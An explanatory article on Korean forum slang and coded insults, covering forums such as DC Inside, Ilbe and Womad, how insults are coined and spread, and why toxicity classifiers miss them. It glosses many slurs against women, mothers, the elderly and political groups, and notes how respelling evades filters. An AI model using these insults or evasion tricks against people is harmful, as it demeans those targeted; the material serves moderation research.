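# Korean forum slang, coded insults and the errors of multilingual toxicity classifiers

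## Korean forums, the Korean script and how a toxicity classifier works

Korean forum slang is the vocabulary that users of South Korea's online discussion boards have developed. Some of it is harmless shorthand, but much of it is insulting, and outsiders often miss the insult because the word looks neutral or meaningless. *Teulttak* (틀딱), for example, is a contemptuous name for an old person that combines a syllable for dentures with the sound of dentures clicking. *Yuchung* (유충) ordinarily means "larva", but on the forums it also means a child. Community slang consists of words or senses like these, which are familiar inside a forum but obscure outside it. A coded insult is one whose hostile meaning depends on knowledge that a group shares.

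Websites, researchers and AI developers use toxicity classifiers to look for abusive text. These models give a text a score or label for offensiveness. They learn from labelled examples, and few of the available examples come from the forums where people use this vocabulary. Some classifiers have learned from no Korean examples.

### The forums

More than 60 percent of Koreans aged 20 to 59 visited an online forum daily, according to a 2022 survey cited in *Korean online communities marked by diversity, intensity and a tad of toxicity* (Lim, 2024). Most Korean forums are independent websites, not sections of a single platform like Reddit, and new ones often start when a group of users leaves an old one. Ilbe and Megalia both split from DC Inside, and Womad split from Megalia.

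DC Inside opened in October 1999 as a site about digital cameras. Its boards are still called galleries, though there are now more than 20,000, on anything from politics to imported snacks. According to The Star's *The chaos inside South Korea’s most notorious online community* (2025), it was the country's eighth most visited website in December 2024, with three million daily users. People can post without an account, and other users see only part of a writer's IP address. Moderation is light and varies by gallery. Some galleries forbid particular words, while most tolerate trolling. Readers can vote posts, but not comments, into a showcase of recommended posts. The site has a conservative reputation, but the galleries differ so much that it is hard to label the whole site politically.

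Ilbe, short for *Ilgan Best* or "daily best", began as an archive of popular DC Inside posts, and the present site dates from April 2010. Anyone can read it, but posting on most boards requires an account. The administrators mostly leave posts alone unless they expect a complaint or a lawsuit. Its users are predominantly far-right and inherited much of their political vocabulary from DC Inside, including the mockery of the late president Roh Moo-hyun. Any association with the site is now damaging. The Korea Times' *Inquisition sweeps through Korean entertainment industry, tying stars to far-right online community* (2026) describes entertainers who had to deny using it, in some cases because of a single word or a turn of dialect.

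In June 2026 the governing Democratic Party introduced a bill that would allow the closure of forums that leave mocking and hateful posts up, as Kim (2026) reported in *민주당 ‘일베 금지법’ 발의*. The following month, a fault in the servers that store Ilbe's images and videos took the site offline for two days, and some people thought it had shut down, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“일베 사이트 폐쇄됐다”…돌연 ‘홈페이지 접속 불가’ 무슨 일?* (2026).

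FM Korea dates from the late 2000s and is named after the video game *Football Manager*, whose players first gathered there. It is now a general forum where members vote popular posts onto a showcase board. *The hatred of all against all?*, a study of abusive vocabulary on eleven Korean platforms, describes FM Korea's main users as men in their twenties and early thirties, and the forum's politics as conservative. *‘탱크데이’는 2002년에 시작됐다* (2026), a column in the progressive weekly Hankyoreh 21, groups FM Korea with Ilbe and some DC Inside boards as relatives of Japan's "net right" forums, where users trade hate speech and far-right talk.

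Megalia and Womad are women's forums. In the spring of 2015, on a DC Inside gallery about the outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS, female users began to answer misogynist posts by turning the same insults on men, a tactic they called mirroring. *Troll Feminism* (Jeong, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the movement, traces the "Megalia phenomenon" to this trolling. DC Inside's moderators banned some of the new words, and supporters opened their own site, Megalian.com, in August 2015. That December, Megalian.com's moderators banned slurs against gay men. Many users left over the ban, and Womad, whose name blends "woman" and "nomad", opened in January 2016 with no such rule. Megalian.com later closed, but Korean speakers still use "Megalia" as a shorthand, usually hostile, for feminists.

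These sites produce more abuse than their size would suggest. *The hatred of all against all?* used 21 insulting keywords to collect 396,496 posts and comments from eleven platforms. The gaming forum Ruliweb supplied 28 percent of the abusive material, Ilbe 25 percent, DC Inside 10 percent and FM Korea 9 percent. The other seven platforms, which include the huge club-hosting services of the web portals Naver and Daum, supplied little more than a quarter. The order within the top four is less reliable, because the data for Ruliweb go back to 2001 but those for DC Inside only to 2015, and a keyword search finds only the words on its list. The sample did not include Megalia or Womad.

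Most of the labelled Korean text in research comes from comments on Naver news articles and YouTube videos rather than from forums. People post these comments from an account and for a general audience. The comments contain plenty of abuse, but a writer who wants strangers to understand an insult has less reason to pick one that only a single gallery would recognise. A classifier trained on them therefore probably encounters forum slang less often than forum readers do.

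### Syllable blocks and word forms

Hangul, the Korean alphabet, groups letters into square syllable blocks. For example, the block 한 (*han*) contains ㅎ (*h*), ㅏ (*a*) and ㄴ (*n*). Each block has one of 19 initial consonants, one of 21 vowels and, optionally, one of 27 final consonants or clusters. Counting the absence of a final consonant as a 28th option, there are 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 possible blocks.

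Computers normally store each syllable block as one character with its own number. If a writer changes one vowel, turning 한 into 헌 (*heon*), a Korean reader sees a small slip in a familiar shape, but the software receives a different character. This makes respelling, which means writing a word in an altered form that readers still recognise, easy in Korean.

Grammar also adds variety, because Korean is an agglutinative language, one that builds word forms by attaching pieces one after another. Particles follow a noun and mark its role in the sentence, while endings follow a verb and mark features such as tense and politeness. The noun *gongbu* (공부), "study", can take both, because adding the verb *hada*, "to do", turns it into the verb "to study".

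| Written form | Pieces | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 공부 (*gongbu*) | study | study |
| 공부를 (*gongbureul*) | study + object particle | study, as the object of a verb |
| 공부만 (*gongbuman*) | study + "only" | only study |
| 공부했다 (*gongbuhaetda*) | study + do + past + plain ending | studied |
| 공부했어요 (*gongbuhaesseoyo*) | study + do + past + polite ending | studied, said politely |

None of these forms has a space inside it. In the last two, the verb stem *ha* and the past marker have also fused into one block, 했, so no cut between blocks can separate them. Spacing between words is flexible too, and people freely drop it online. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this combination of flexible spacing and rich word forms as a reason Korean text can change on the surface without losing its meaning.

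A simple blocklist handles all this badly. If it matches only whole words, it misses an insult with a particle attached. If it matches the insult's sequence of syllable blocks anywhere in the text, it also flags innocent words that contain that sequence. New coinages are even harder to catch because no dictionary lists them. *The hatred of all against all?* used Soynlp, a software library that can pick out newly coined words in unspaced Korean text without labelled examples.

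### From a comment to a decision

A classifier processes text in a fixed sequence of steps rather than looking words up in a list of insults, and each step can go wrong in a different way.

The software first cuts the comment into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which the developers compiled from pieces that were frequent in a large collection of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one is split into several. A tokenizer with no entry for *teulttak* might cut it into 틀, which also means "frame", and 딱, which also means "exactly", and neither piece is an insult.

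Each token then becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The model's layers adjust each vector according to the tokens around it, so the vector for *yuchung* in a post about beetles should differ from the one in a complaint about noisy children. This works only to the extent that the model's training text included the word in both settings. The model acquires most of this ability in pretraining, when it learns to predict missing words in a large amount of unlabelled text.

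A final layer condenses the result to one number. If *h* is the vector that summarises the comment, a common form of the score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant. The formula squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1: a value of 0 for *w*·*h* + *b* gives a score of 0.5, and a value of 2 gives about 0.88. Developers set *w* and *b*, and usually adjust the layers below too, by fine-tuning: they run labelled comments through the model and correct it whenever its score strays from the label.

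The last step is to apply a threshold, which turns the score into a decision. A comment that scores 0.8 counts as offensive at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold. *The hatred of all against all?* used an existing hate-speech model to filter out harmless posts that contained keywords like *yuchung*. It set the threshold at 0.9 to avoid losing data needlessly, presumably so that a post would be removed only when the model's classification was very clear. A platform that deletes comments automatically faces a similar choice, since a low threshold leads to more wrongly deleted comments.

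### Offensive language and hate speech

The meaning of the score depends on how the labels were defined. Offensive language insults, demeans or ridicules someone, with or without swear words. Hate speech is offensive language that targets people for a shared characteristic such as sex, region or ethnicity. "Toxic" is a looser term that covers both.

*From Ground Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of Korean political comments, includes samples that help show where criticism becomes offensive. In one, a writer angry about President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in December 2024 asks whether the target can think at all and calls him dim. This comment is labelled offensive, but it isn't hate speech, because it attacks one man for what he did. Another comment, which says that martial law was wrong and that Yoon should step down, is labelled non-offensive because blunt criticism is not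 an insult.

The boundary between hate speech and ordinary offence is less settled. A slur against Chinese people is hate speech under any of the usual definitions. *Jwappal* (좌빨), an insult that paints left-wingers as pro-North Korean communists, is harder to classify because it targets a political camp. *The hatred of all against all?* includes it among its hateful keywords, but it would count as ordinary offence in a dataset that limits hate speech to attacks on traits such as sex and ethnicity. Two classifiers can therefore label the same comment differently even if each applies its own definition correctly, and scores from different datasets are not directly comparable.

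Comments can also be implicitly offensive, using sarcasm, allusion or slang to insult without recognised profanity. Coded insults fall into this category and are difficult for human labellers as well as models, because an annotator who does not know the code has no reason to mark the comment.

### Precision, recall and F1

If 100 comments include 20 offensive ones and a classifier flags 16 comments, 12 of them offensive, it has raised 4 false alarms and missed 8 offensive comments.

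Precision is the share of flagged comments that are actually offensive, or 12 out of 16 (75 percent). Recall is the share of offensive comments that the classifier flagged, or 12 out of 20 (60 percent). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one. Here it is 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60), or 66.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy is higher, at 88 percent, because it also counts the 76 harmless comments that the classifier correctly left unflagged. But a program that flagged nothing would reach 80 percent accuracy on the same comments, which is why researchers prefer F1. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

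An F1 score can hide a classifier's poor performance on slang. If 10 of 20 offensive comments use plain swear words and 10 use forum slang, a classifier that catches all of the first group and 2 of the second has an overall recall of 60 percent, but its recall on slang is 20 percent. Only a test that scores the slang separately would show this.

Some papers report F1 for the offensive class alone, as above, while others report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. For the 100 comments, the harmless class has an F1 of 92.7, so macro F1 is 79.7, thirteen points higher than the offensive-class F1 for the same decisions.

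### Classifiers by language, and prompted language models

Classifiers also differ in the languages they are trained on. An English-only classifier is pretrained on English text and then trained on English toxicity labels. A Korean-only classifier starts from a model pretrained on Korean, such as KcBERT, which was pretrained on Naver news comments. A multilingual classifier starts from a model pretrained on many languages, often with toxicity labels in only some of them. Its developers hope that what it learns from labelled English or German will transfer to languages with few or no labels.

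Lee and colleagues tested several of these on Korean sentences in ordinary spelling, half of them toxic and half neutral rewrites. HateBERT, an English model further trained on Reddit posts, scored an F1 of 36.56, and a multilingual classifier built on XLM-R scored 79.28. After fine-tuning on similar Korean sentences, they scored 76.69 and 95.06. OffensiveRoBERTa, which the paper labels as English, rose from 33.29 to 91.86, but the paper cites a multilingual model file for it, so this improvement is poor evidence of what an English-only model can learn.

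On a test set that is half toxic, a program that gives every sentence the same label has a macro F1 of 33.3. If Lee and colleagues averaged over the two classes, the starting scores mean that HateBERT and offensiveRoBERTa hardly separated toxic from neutral Korean before the extra training. The sentences came from an existing set of toxic and neutral pairs, not from a sample of forum posts, so even the score of 95.06 is weak evidence of how the fine-tuned model would do on a DC Inside gallery.

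Unlike a toxicity classifier, a general language model doesn't need to be trained on toxicity labels. The user describes the task in a prompt, perhaps with a definition of hate speech and a few worked examples, and the model writes a verdict. It can use what it learned about slang from its training text, including pages that explain the slang. It may also give a reason, while a classifier gives only a score. But it costs more per comment, its answer can change with the wording of the prompt, and there is usually no threshold to adjust. Lee and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 five examples in the prompt and found that much smaller classifiers, once fine-tuned on their Korean data, came close to it or beat it. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, though, and newer models may well do better on the same test.

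## How a forum insult is coined, spreads and changes meaning

Any model that processes forum posts has to handle words that users are still inventing. Sometimes users build a new word from pieces of old ones, and sometimes they give an old word a hostile meaning. Checking the text against a dictionary can flag a new word as unfamiliar, but it won't reveal an old word's new meaning because the spelling hasn't changed.

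### How users make the words

Clipping keeps one syllable block from each word of a phrase and drops the rest. *Gapbunssa* (갑분싸) comes from *gapjagi bunwigi ssahaejim* (갑자기 분위기 싸해짐), "suddenly the mood goes cold". People use it to tease someone whose remark has killed a conversation. A newcomer cannot easily work out the full phrase from the clipped form, because *bun* could also be the start of *bunno* (분노), "anger", or *bunseok* (분석), "analysis".

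Blending joins part of one word to another. A harmless example is *hokangseu* (호캉스), a holiday spent in a hotel, from "hotel" and the French *vacances*. Insulting blends often replace a single syllable block. *Gaedokgyo* (개독교) replaces the first block of *gidokgyo* (기독교), "Christianity", with *gae*, "dog". Players of the team game *League of Legends* call people who play the "top" position *tapsinbyeongja* (탑신병자), which replaces the first block of *jeongsinbyeongja* (정신병자), "mental patient", with the English word "top". Readers need to recognise the original word to get the joke.

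*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,785 new words from Korean news articles since 2020. Abbreviations and blends make up 396 of them, about 22 percent, and fixed phrases of two or more words make up 58.9 percent. The collection leaves out expressions confined to one group, so these proportions describe newspaper vocabulary and may be quite different on a forum.

A third process adds a derogatory ending. The best known is *-chung* (충), from the Chinese character for "insect", which turns the word before it into a name for an annoying or contemptible person. *Seolmyeongchung* (설명충), from *seolmyeong*, "explanation", is someone who explains things nobody asked about. Lim and Kwon (2024), who reviewed the Korean research on the ending, cite examples with whole nouns, with roots that cannot stand alone, and with clipped words, such as *bumeokchung* (부먹충), "pour-and-eat insect",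 for people who pour the sauce over their sweet-and-sour pork when others would rather dip. A program that flagged every word ending in 충 would also flag *bochung* (보충), "supplement", and *hwakchung* (확충), "expansion".

The ending *-nyeo* (녀), "woman", is even less reliable as a warning sign because it forms both insults and compliments. *Doenjangnyeo* (된장녀), "soybean-paste woman", is an insult for women whom the speaker considers extravagant, while *hunnyeo* (훈녀), recorded in the same year, means an attractive woman. In *신어의 빈도와 사용 추이*, a study of how long new Korean words last, Nam Kilim (2019) counted 7,119 uses of *doenjangnyeo* and 8,590 of *hunnyeo* in the news over about ten years.

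Forum users freely mix native Korean words, Sino-Korean words built on Chinese roots, and loanwords, mostly from English. *Eogeuro* (어그로) comes from the gaming term "aggro", which originally referred to drawing an enemy's attention. On forums it means provoking people to get attention, and it is usually used with the native Korean verb *kkeulda*, "to pull". *Mamchung* (맘충), an insult for mothers, joins the English "mom" to the Sino-Korean ending *-chung* (충), "insect". A model trained only on the English spelling of a word has no direct way to recognise it in Hangul.

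The last process gives a standard word a second sense. A *seonbi* (선비) was a Confucian scholar of the Joseon dynasty, but on the forums it is someone who spoils the fun by objecting to a joke. *밈과 신조어로 읽는 인터넷 커뮤니티의 부족주의* (Park In-seong, 2022), a study of memes on male-dominated forums, describes a similar change in a personal name. Users of a *League of Legends* gallery took the name Hyeji from a real player and applied it to women who play the game, to mock their skill. Ilbe users similarly gave *minjuhwa*, "democratisation", a second sense. *고유명사 결합 신어에 대한 고찰* (Kang Hyeon-ju, 2025), a study of new words that contain proper names, discusses a friendlier case, *Wonyoung-jeok sago*, "Wonyoung-like thinking", after the pop singer Jang Wonyoung. Readers can tell that this phrase is new because the name is joined to the suffix *-jeok* and the noun *sago*, whereas Hyeji the insult looks the same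 as the common first name.

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) searched 12.8 million documents, including newspapers, video comments, forum posts and transcribed conversation, and dated 4,271 new words. It excluded new senses of old words because it is hard to say when a new sense became established, whereas the first appearance of a new form can be observed. Nam's counts also exclude them, since an automatic search for *seonbi* cannot separate the sense "historical scholar" from the sense "killjoy". The best evidence on the age of Korean slang therefore covers clippings, blends and derivatives, but almost none of the insults that are hardest to detect.

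### Polite endings, irony and belonging

Ordinary polite words can also be insults. Korean verb endings show how the speaker is treating the person addressed, from the intimate *-hae* through the polite *-haeyo* to the formal *-hamnida*. A separate marker, *-si-*, shows respect for the person the sentence is about. A speaker can tell a friend that something is impressive with *daedanhae* (대단해). *Daedanhasineyo* (대단하시네요) says the same thing respectfully. But posted under a stranger's boast, it can easily mean that the boast is ridiculous. Each part of the word is courteous, and the comment contains no profanity for a filter to detect.

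Lucien Brown studied impoliteness in Korean television dramas in *Mind your own esteemed business* (2013). He concluded that honorifics alone can convey sarcasm, and that the sarcasm is strongest when they refer to norms the people involved share. Beginning learners of Korean often miss it and think the speaker is being polite.

Honorifics have uses besides respect and sarcasm. *Exploring Korean Politeness Across Online and Offline Interactions* (Kim, 2024) introduces research on family group chats in which a married couple of the same age use polite endings to treat each other as equals, while mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law use them to save face or show affection. To interpret a polite ending, a reader therefore needs to know who is writing to whom and what is normal between them. Strangers on DC Inside ordinarily address one another without polite endings, so a sudden *-yo* or *-hamnida*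 stands out there, though it would not on a forum where everyone writes politely. The research covers television scripts and family messages, so applying it to forums is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Abusive comments can be worded politely. One, from a dataset of offensive Korean, tells the former president Moon Jae-in to put his own family into public rental housing. Its verb is *deureogaseyo* (들어가세요), a polite form that a shop assistant might use to invite a customer in. The hostility comes from the suggestion, a particle that makes it dismissive, and a pun that turns the president's name into "criminal".

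Irony also protects the person who posts an insult. Park In-seong argues that users treat their boards as a kind of role-play, in which everyone wears a mask and it is odd to take abuse seriously. Users call anyone who objects a *seonbi* or a *jinjichung* (진지충, "serious insect"). This makes it difficult for forum members to complain about a word, since complaining invites ridicule.

Knowing the slang also shows that a user belongs. According to Park, anybody may copy a forum meme, but regulars are strict about the setting in which it fits, and knowing the original is a sign of membership. Viewers of live-streaming channels have names for themselves, such as *teusu* (트수, from Twitch and *baeksu*, "jobless person"), and jokes that only followers of one channel understand. The obscurity of such slang is partly a side effect of clipping, but it is also part of the appeal, because an expression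 that everyone understood would be less useful for showing membership.

Park works from examples and cultural theory, without surveying users or counting posts. His explanation of why people write this way is plausible, but it is an interpretation.

### How much forum abuse is slang

The most direct estimate comes from Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *K/DA*, a paper on generating training data for models that rewrite offensive Korean in neutral language. They collected 1,000 comments from Korean online communities, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, classified 22 percent as explicitly offensive, 23 percent as implicitly offensive and 55 percent as neutral. The researchers then divided the implicitly offensive comments into three groups.

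| Type of comment | Share of its group | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 55% |
| Explicitly offensive | | 22% |
| Implicitly offensive | | 23% |
| – community slang | 53% | about 12% |
| – disregard and mockery | 36% | about 8% |
| – altered profanity and slang | 11% | about 3% |

Roughly one comment in eight was thus offensive through community slang. That is a little over a quarter of all the offensive comments, a large share for a filter to miss. The paper's figure caption calls the whole sample "offensive comments", which cannot be right if 55 percent are neutral. The 23 percent is therefore the share of implicit cases in the whole sample, and these make up about half of the offensive comments.

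If the 1,000 comments were a random sample, chance would leave the slang figure between about 10 and 14 percent. The sorting of the comments is a bigger source of doubt. A model that did not know a coded insult would probably have labelled the comment neutral, which would make the 12 percent figure too low. On the other hand, the slang category is broad. The example given for it is a comment telling a *Kim yeosa* (김여사, "Madam Kim"), a stock name for a woman who drives badly, to stay at home and look after the children. Many Koreans who never visit a forum know the name.

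Human readers also disagree about such judgments. Jeon and colleagues paid 15 native speakers in their twenties and thirties to check the sentences that their system generated and filtered. The readers' agreement was 0.17 on one judging task and 0.23 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attributed the low scores partly to differing ideas of what counts as sarcasm and partly to readers who did not often encounter the slang. These readers were not sorting the 1,000 comments, but their disagreement suggests that another group would have sorted those comments differently.

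It is also unclear how far the estimate applies to forums in general. The researchers drew the slang for their system from 185,968 comments, of which 77 percent came from popular posts on FM Korea and only 1 percent from DC Inside. They give no such breakdown for the 1,000. If those came from the same pool, the estimate mainly describes popular posts on one site, where obscure gallery jokes are presumably rarer.

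### From a thread to the newspapers

Jeong Han-dero (2019), in *신어의 탄생, 사회와 문화를 담다*, describes how a new word usually develops. Somebody combines familiar pieces in a new way, a community settles on a meaning, the internet and the press spread the new word, and eventually the National Institute of Korean Language includes it in its published lists of new words.

Coining a phrase on the forums often depends on repetition. Park describes *kkujungeul* (꾸준글), "persistent posts", in which a user puts the same text on one gallery after another to get attention. Most readers ignore it at first. Sometimes a later reader finds a new joke in it, and people begin using the phrase in ways that have little to do with the original post. *Gapbunssa* has links to live-streaming, but it became popular partly because users posted it repeatedly on several DC Inside galleries. Park notes that even someone who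 reads the source text will struggle to see what was funny.

Users then carry the word to other forums. Park calls DC Inside an exporter of memes, which other forums adopt and rework. In the later 2010s, slang also began to spread through live-streaming chat, because the same people watched streams and posted on forums. Moderators can interrupt this spread by banning a word, but Jeon and colleagues observe that users then change its spelling, which creates new variants.

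According to Park, the insect ending *chung* began in DC Inside's galleries and spread widely in the early to mid-2010s. By 2017 it was common on the big general platforms. Lim and Kwon report a 2018 study by Ann, who collected 3,426 texts from Daum, Naver and Twitter and found *chung* 175 times, making it the 28th most frequent of 7,975 nouns. Because Ann had searched for texts about hostility to adolescents, the ranking shows that the word was well established in discussions of that subject, but not how common it was in Korean as a whole.

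Nam's study is the most systematic evidence on what happens to new words after they are coined. Starting in 2015, the National Institute's survey searched about 130 news outlets on Naver for words first recorded ten years earlier. A word counted as a survivor if it had appeared at least 20 times, in at least 10 articles, and in at least five different years. Between 27 and 33 percent of the words recorded in each year from 2005 to 2009 survived. Many others disappeared almost at once, including 175 of the 588 words recorded in 2009, which were never used after that year.

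Forum insults probably fall out of use at a higher rate than the words in Nam's study, which had all reached the press already. Many gallery jokes never do. The study also gives little information about how people used the words that lasted. *Doenjangnyeo* was among the ten most frequent words from 2006, but a newspaper may print an insult to criticise it, and a count of appearances does not distinguish criticism from use.

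News counts can also understate how common a word is if people mostly use it in their own writing. Nam compared three expressions across Naver's news, blogs and *cafés*, its discussion clubs, in July 2019. "Panmunjom Declaration", the 2018 agreement between the two Koreas, appeared 118,114 times in the news and 10,667 times in the cafés. *Heuksujeo* (흙수저), "dirt spoon", a name for someone born to parents without money, appeared 34,776 times in the news, 32,635 times in the cafés, and nearly twice as often in blogs as in the news. Even research on chat language tends to collect words late. *Morpho-Phonological Patterns of Recent Korean Neologisms* (Ahn and Egorova, 2020) covers words used in text messages but takes its examples from newspapers and online dictionaries.

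The *KoAGE* lexicon is an improvement because it includes informal sources. Kim and colleagues dated each word from a dated reference where they could, and otherwise from the earliest use they found in the right sense. Their dates fell within a year of the lexicographers' dates for 90 percent of the words they could check. But the lexicon gives only one year for each word, so it doesn't show how many months passed between the word's first thread, its arrival on other forums and its first appearance under a news article. Someone updating a classifier would most like to know that interval.

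Dictionaries are the last to mark a word as an insult. In 2021 the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization, a body set up by the web portals, formed a committee of six experts to review discriminatory entries and example sentences in the portals' online dictionaries. According to its report, *국어사전의 차별·비하표현에 대한 평정 보고서* (2022), the Naver and Kakao dictionaries began to display warnings on derogatory words early in 2022, starting with expressions about disability, race and national origin. Forum coinages will probably not get such warnings for a long time, if they stay in use long enough to have an entry at all.

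### Forgotten origins, fading and hardening

As a word spreads, most of its new users never see the thread it came from. A harmless example is *jjalbang* (짤방), now a general word for a picture posted online. It is short for *jjallim bangji*, "deletion prevention", because users of DC Inside, then a photo site, attached irrelevant pictures to their text posts to stop moderators from deleting them. People kept using the word after that reason had gone. Imported material loses its history in the same way. Pepe, the cartoon frog that became a mascot of the American far right, reached DC Inside as a picture of a sad loser, and users there mostly used it without the political meaning.

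Insults can also lose their force. Lim and Kwon describe how *-chung* has drifted from contempt for others towards jokes about oneself. Someone who calls himself a *chulgeunchung* (출근충), a "commuting insect", is complaining about having to go to work. In this use, the ending has lost most of the annoyance and hatred it expresses elsewhere. Park sees the same weakening in *hyeom* (혐), "hatred", which users put in front of the names of television contestants they disliked. Users also called the audience of one game show *hyeomcheongja* (혐청자), a blend of "hatred" and "viewer". As *hyeom* weakened, they needed *geukhyeom* (극혐), "extreme hatred", to sound as though they meant it.

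Park is more wary of self-deprecating jokes. He argues that since the late 2010s users have insulted themselves first so that they can insult others more freely, because a self-declared loser has already accepted the blame. If so, a post full of self-mockery may lead up to an attack. This is compatible with Lim and Kwon's account, which describes what the word expresses when speakers apply it to themselves, while Park is concerned with what they do next. Neither account gives counts that would show which use is more common. A classifier that learned to treat every *-chung* as hostile, or all self-mockery as harmless, would sometimes be wrong.

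Other words become harsher, as *seonbi* has with the form *ssipseonbi* (씹선비), which adds a vulgar prefix. A word may also become more offensive because of where people think it came from. In the late 2010s, Park writes, other forums began to screen out vocabulary from DC Inside because of its closeness to Ilbe. Users of those forums still called Ilbe users *ilbechung* (일베충), with the insect ending, and considered the insult justified because of its target.

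### Gukppong

*Gukppong* (국뽕) is a mocking word for excessive national pride. It combines *guk*, Sino-Korean for "nation", with *ppong*, slang for methamphetamine. *Ppong* comes from *hiropon*, the Korean form of a Japanese brand name. The word implies that someone who boasts about Korea is high on the nation, and the standard joke is that he has been injecting it.

The origin of the word *gukppong* is uncertain. Seohoi Stephanie Park gives two accounts in *Gukppong*, an article for the magazine Korea Exposé. Some people think the word arose to ridicule national pride after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, while others trace it to DC Inside in the early 2000s. Park cites no early post to support either account.

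By August 2013 *gukppong* was in ordinary use in video comments. SoraNews24's *Do you know Gangnam Style?* (2013) reported on Koreans who were tired of hearing foreigners asked whether they knew the singer Psy or had tried kimchi. Their favourite example was a reporter at a US State Department briefing who asked about South Korea's ballistic missiles and then about Psy. Commenters under the video called this *gukppong*. At this stage the insult was aimed at people who embarrassed the country by praising it.

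In April 2020 a journalist wrote a column in the newspaper Hankyoreh about becoming a "*gukppong* reporter" during the COVID-19 pandemic, saying he would gladly take the name and arguing that the crisis could be an opportunity for Korea. Cho Kuk, a former justice minister, shared the column on Facebook and quoted the line about taking the name, as Lim Juhyung reported in *'Willing to Endure Nationalism' Cho Kuk Quietly Supports Government's COVID-19 Response*. The line makes sense only if the word was still mildly insulting, but a former minister could now repeat it in public without seeming coarse.

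By January 2022 the word had also become a label for a type of content. The Korea Economic Institute's *Jingoism in the Digital Age* (2022) describes *gukppong* YouTube channels with large numbers of subscribers, though it still presents the word as a criticism of patriotism so strong that it resembles a drug. A viewer who says he watches *gukppong* channels may only be naming the genre.

These reports are snapshots and do not show how often people used each sense or whether the older one declined, but they do show the mocking sense surviving alongside milder ones. A classifier would have to determine whether the writer was mocking someone, describing a video or accepting the name with some pride. A list of offensive words cannot make that distinction, whether or not it includes *gukppong*.

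### Using a word without knowing

The drug reference in *gukppong* has faded enough that a newspaper columnist thought readers needed reminding of it. The Asia Business Daily's *The Disturbing Meaning Behind "Gukppong"* connects the word with *mayak gimbap* (마약김밥), "drug gimbap", a name for rice rolls said to be addictively good. After a lesson on drug prevention, pupils at an elementary school discussed such names, then wrote to a nearby shop called Mayak Gimbap, asking the owner to change the name and suggesting new ones. The owner took the letters well. The disagreement was only about whether a word that people used without thinking should stay on a sign that children walk past, and nobody accused him of promoting drugs.

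Disputes over a word are much less friendly when it is associated with a particular forum, as they were when people suspected entertainers of using Ilbe. The accusers, much like forum members, treated knowing an expression as a sign of belonging. That inference is reasonable while a word stays within one gallery. Once the word has spread through other forums, streaming chat and the press, a person may have picked it up almost anywhere, so using it is weak evidence of what they read or believe. Treating it as proof punishes people who do not know the word's history, while experienced users can avoid the words they know will give them away.

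## Gendered insults and the dispute over mirroring

In arguments between men and women on Korean forums, readers often judge from one word which side a writer is on. Male users coined most of the older insults for women, and Koreans still disagree about whether the mirrored versions that women aimed at men were satire or hate speech. Anyone who labels forum text for a classifier has to take a position in that dispute.

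### Five names for women

*Doenjangnyeo* (된장녀), "soybean-paste woman", was in use by 2006. According to *Mirroring misogyny in Hell Chosŏn* (Kim 2021), an article on the online feuds of 2015 and 2016, it mocked female students who ate cheap bean-paste stew for lunch and then spent more on coffee than on the meal. Starbucks had opened its first Korean branch near Ewha Womans University in 1999, when most Koreans drank instant coffee, and a Starbucks mug suggested sophistication. In a popular satire of a day in her life, the *doenjangnyeo* eats a doughnut and feels like a New Yorker, gets an older male student to buy her lunch, and dreams of marrying a doctor with a big car. Much of Psy's "Gangnam Style" parodies the same figure.

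*Boseulachi* (보슬아치) seems to have appeared on forums in the same year, though some people trace it, without good evidence, to the dial-up bulletin boards of the 1990s. It blends a vulgar word for the female genitals with *byeoseulachi* (벼슬아치), an old word for a government official. It is used to accuse a woman of treating her sex as a rank that entitles her to favours. The blend keeps only the first syllable block of the obscene word, so a filter that looks for the whole word will miss it.

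*Kimchinyeo* (김치녀), "kimchi woman", was in use on DC Inside by the early 2010s and was later used mainly on Ilbe. The stereotype is a woman in her twenties or thirties who judges men by their money and expects a boyfriend or husband to pay for dates and luxury bags. Users also invented two stereotypes to contrast with her. The *seusinyeo* (스시녀), "sushi woman", was a supposedly submissive Japanese woman. The *gaenyeomnyeo* (개념녀), "woman with sense", was a Korean woman who did not behave like a *kimchinyeo*, and the apparent compliment depended on her behaving as the men on the forum wanted.

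*Kim yeosa* (김여사), "Madam Kim", the stock name for a bad woman driver, is harder to date. *Yeosa* is a respectful title for a married woman, and Kim is the most common Korean surname. People still use the phrase respectfully, and newspapers use it for the wives of Presidents Moon Jae-in, Yoon Suk Yeol and Lee Jae-myung, who are all surnamed Kim. A political comment that contains the phrase may therefore have nothing to do with driving.

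*Mamchung* (맘충, "mom insect") was in use by 2015. The stereotypical *mamchung* pushes an expensive pram with one hand and holds a Starbucks coffee in the other, and her husband pays for both. Some users also apply the word to mothers they think are raising their children badly. Kim treats *doenjangnyeo*, *kimchinyeo* and *mamchung* as versions of one stereotype, applied to women first as students, then as girlfriends and wives, and finally as mothers.

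Kim's article is more reliable on the words' meanings than on their dates. It links *kimchinyeo* to the anger that followed a 1999 court ruling, about a decade before the word's use on DC Inside, and it says Ilbe closed in 2015, although the site is still running.

### From one woman to any woman

Jeong traces how an insult for one person became a name for women in general. The first big online quarrel between men and women followed the Constitutional Court's 1999 ruling against extra civil-service exam points for men who had completed military service. Male users spread invented stories about women's organisations and called feminists *kkolpemi*, which Jeong translates as "unintelligible feminist". They then challenged female users to explain what the *kkolpemi* believed. If a woman could explain it, the men concluded that she was a *kkolpemi*, and if she could not, they took this as proof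 that women made no sense and called her one anyway.

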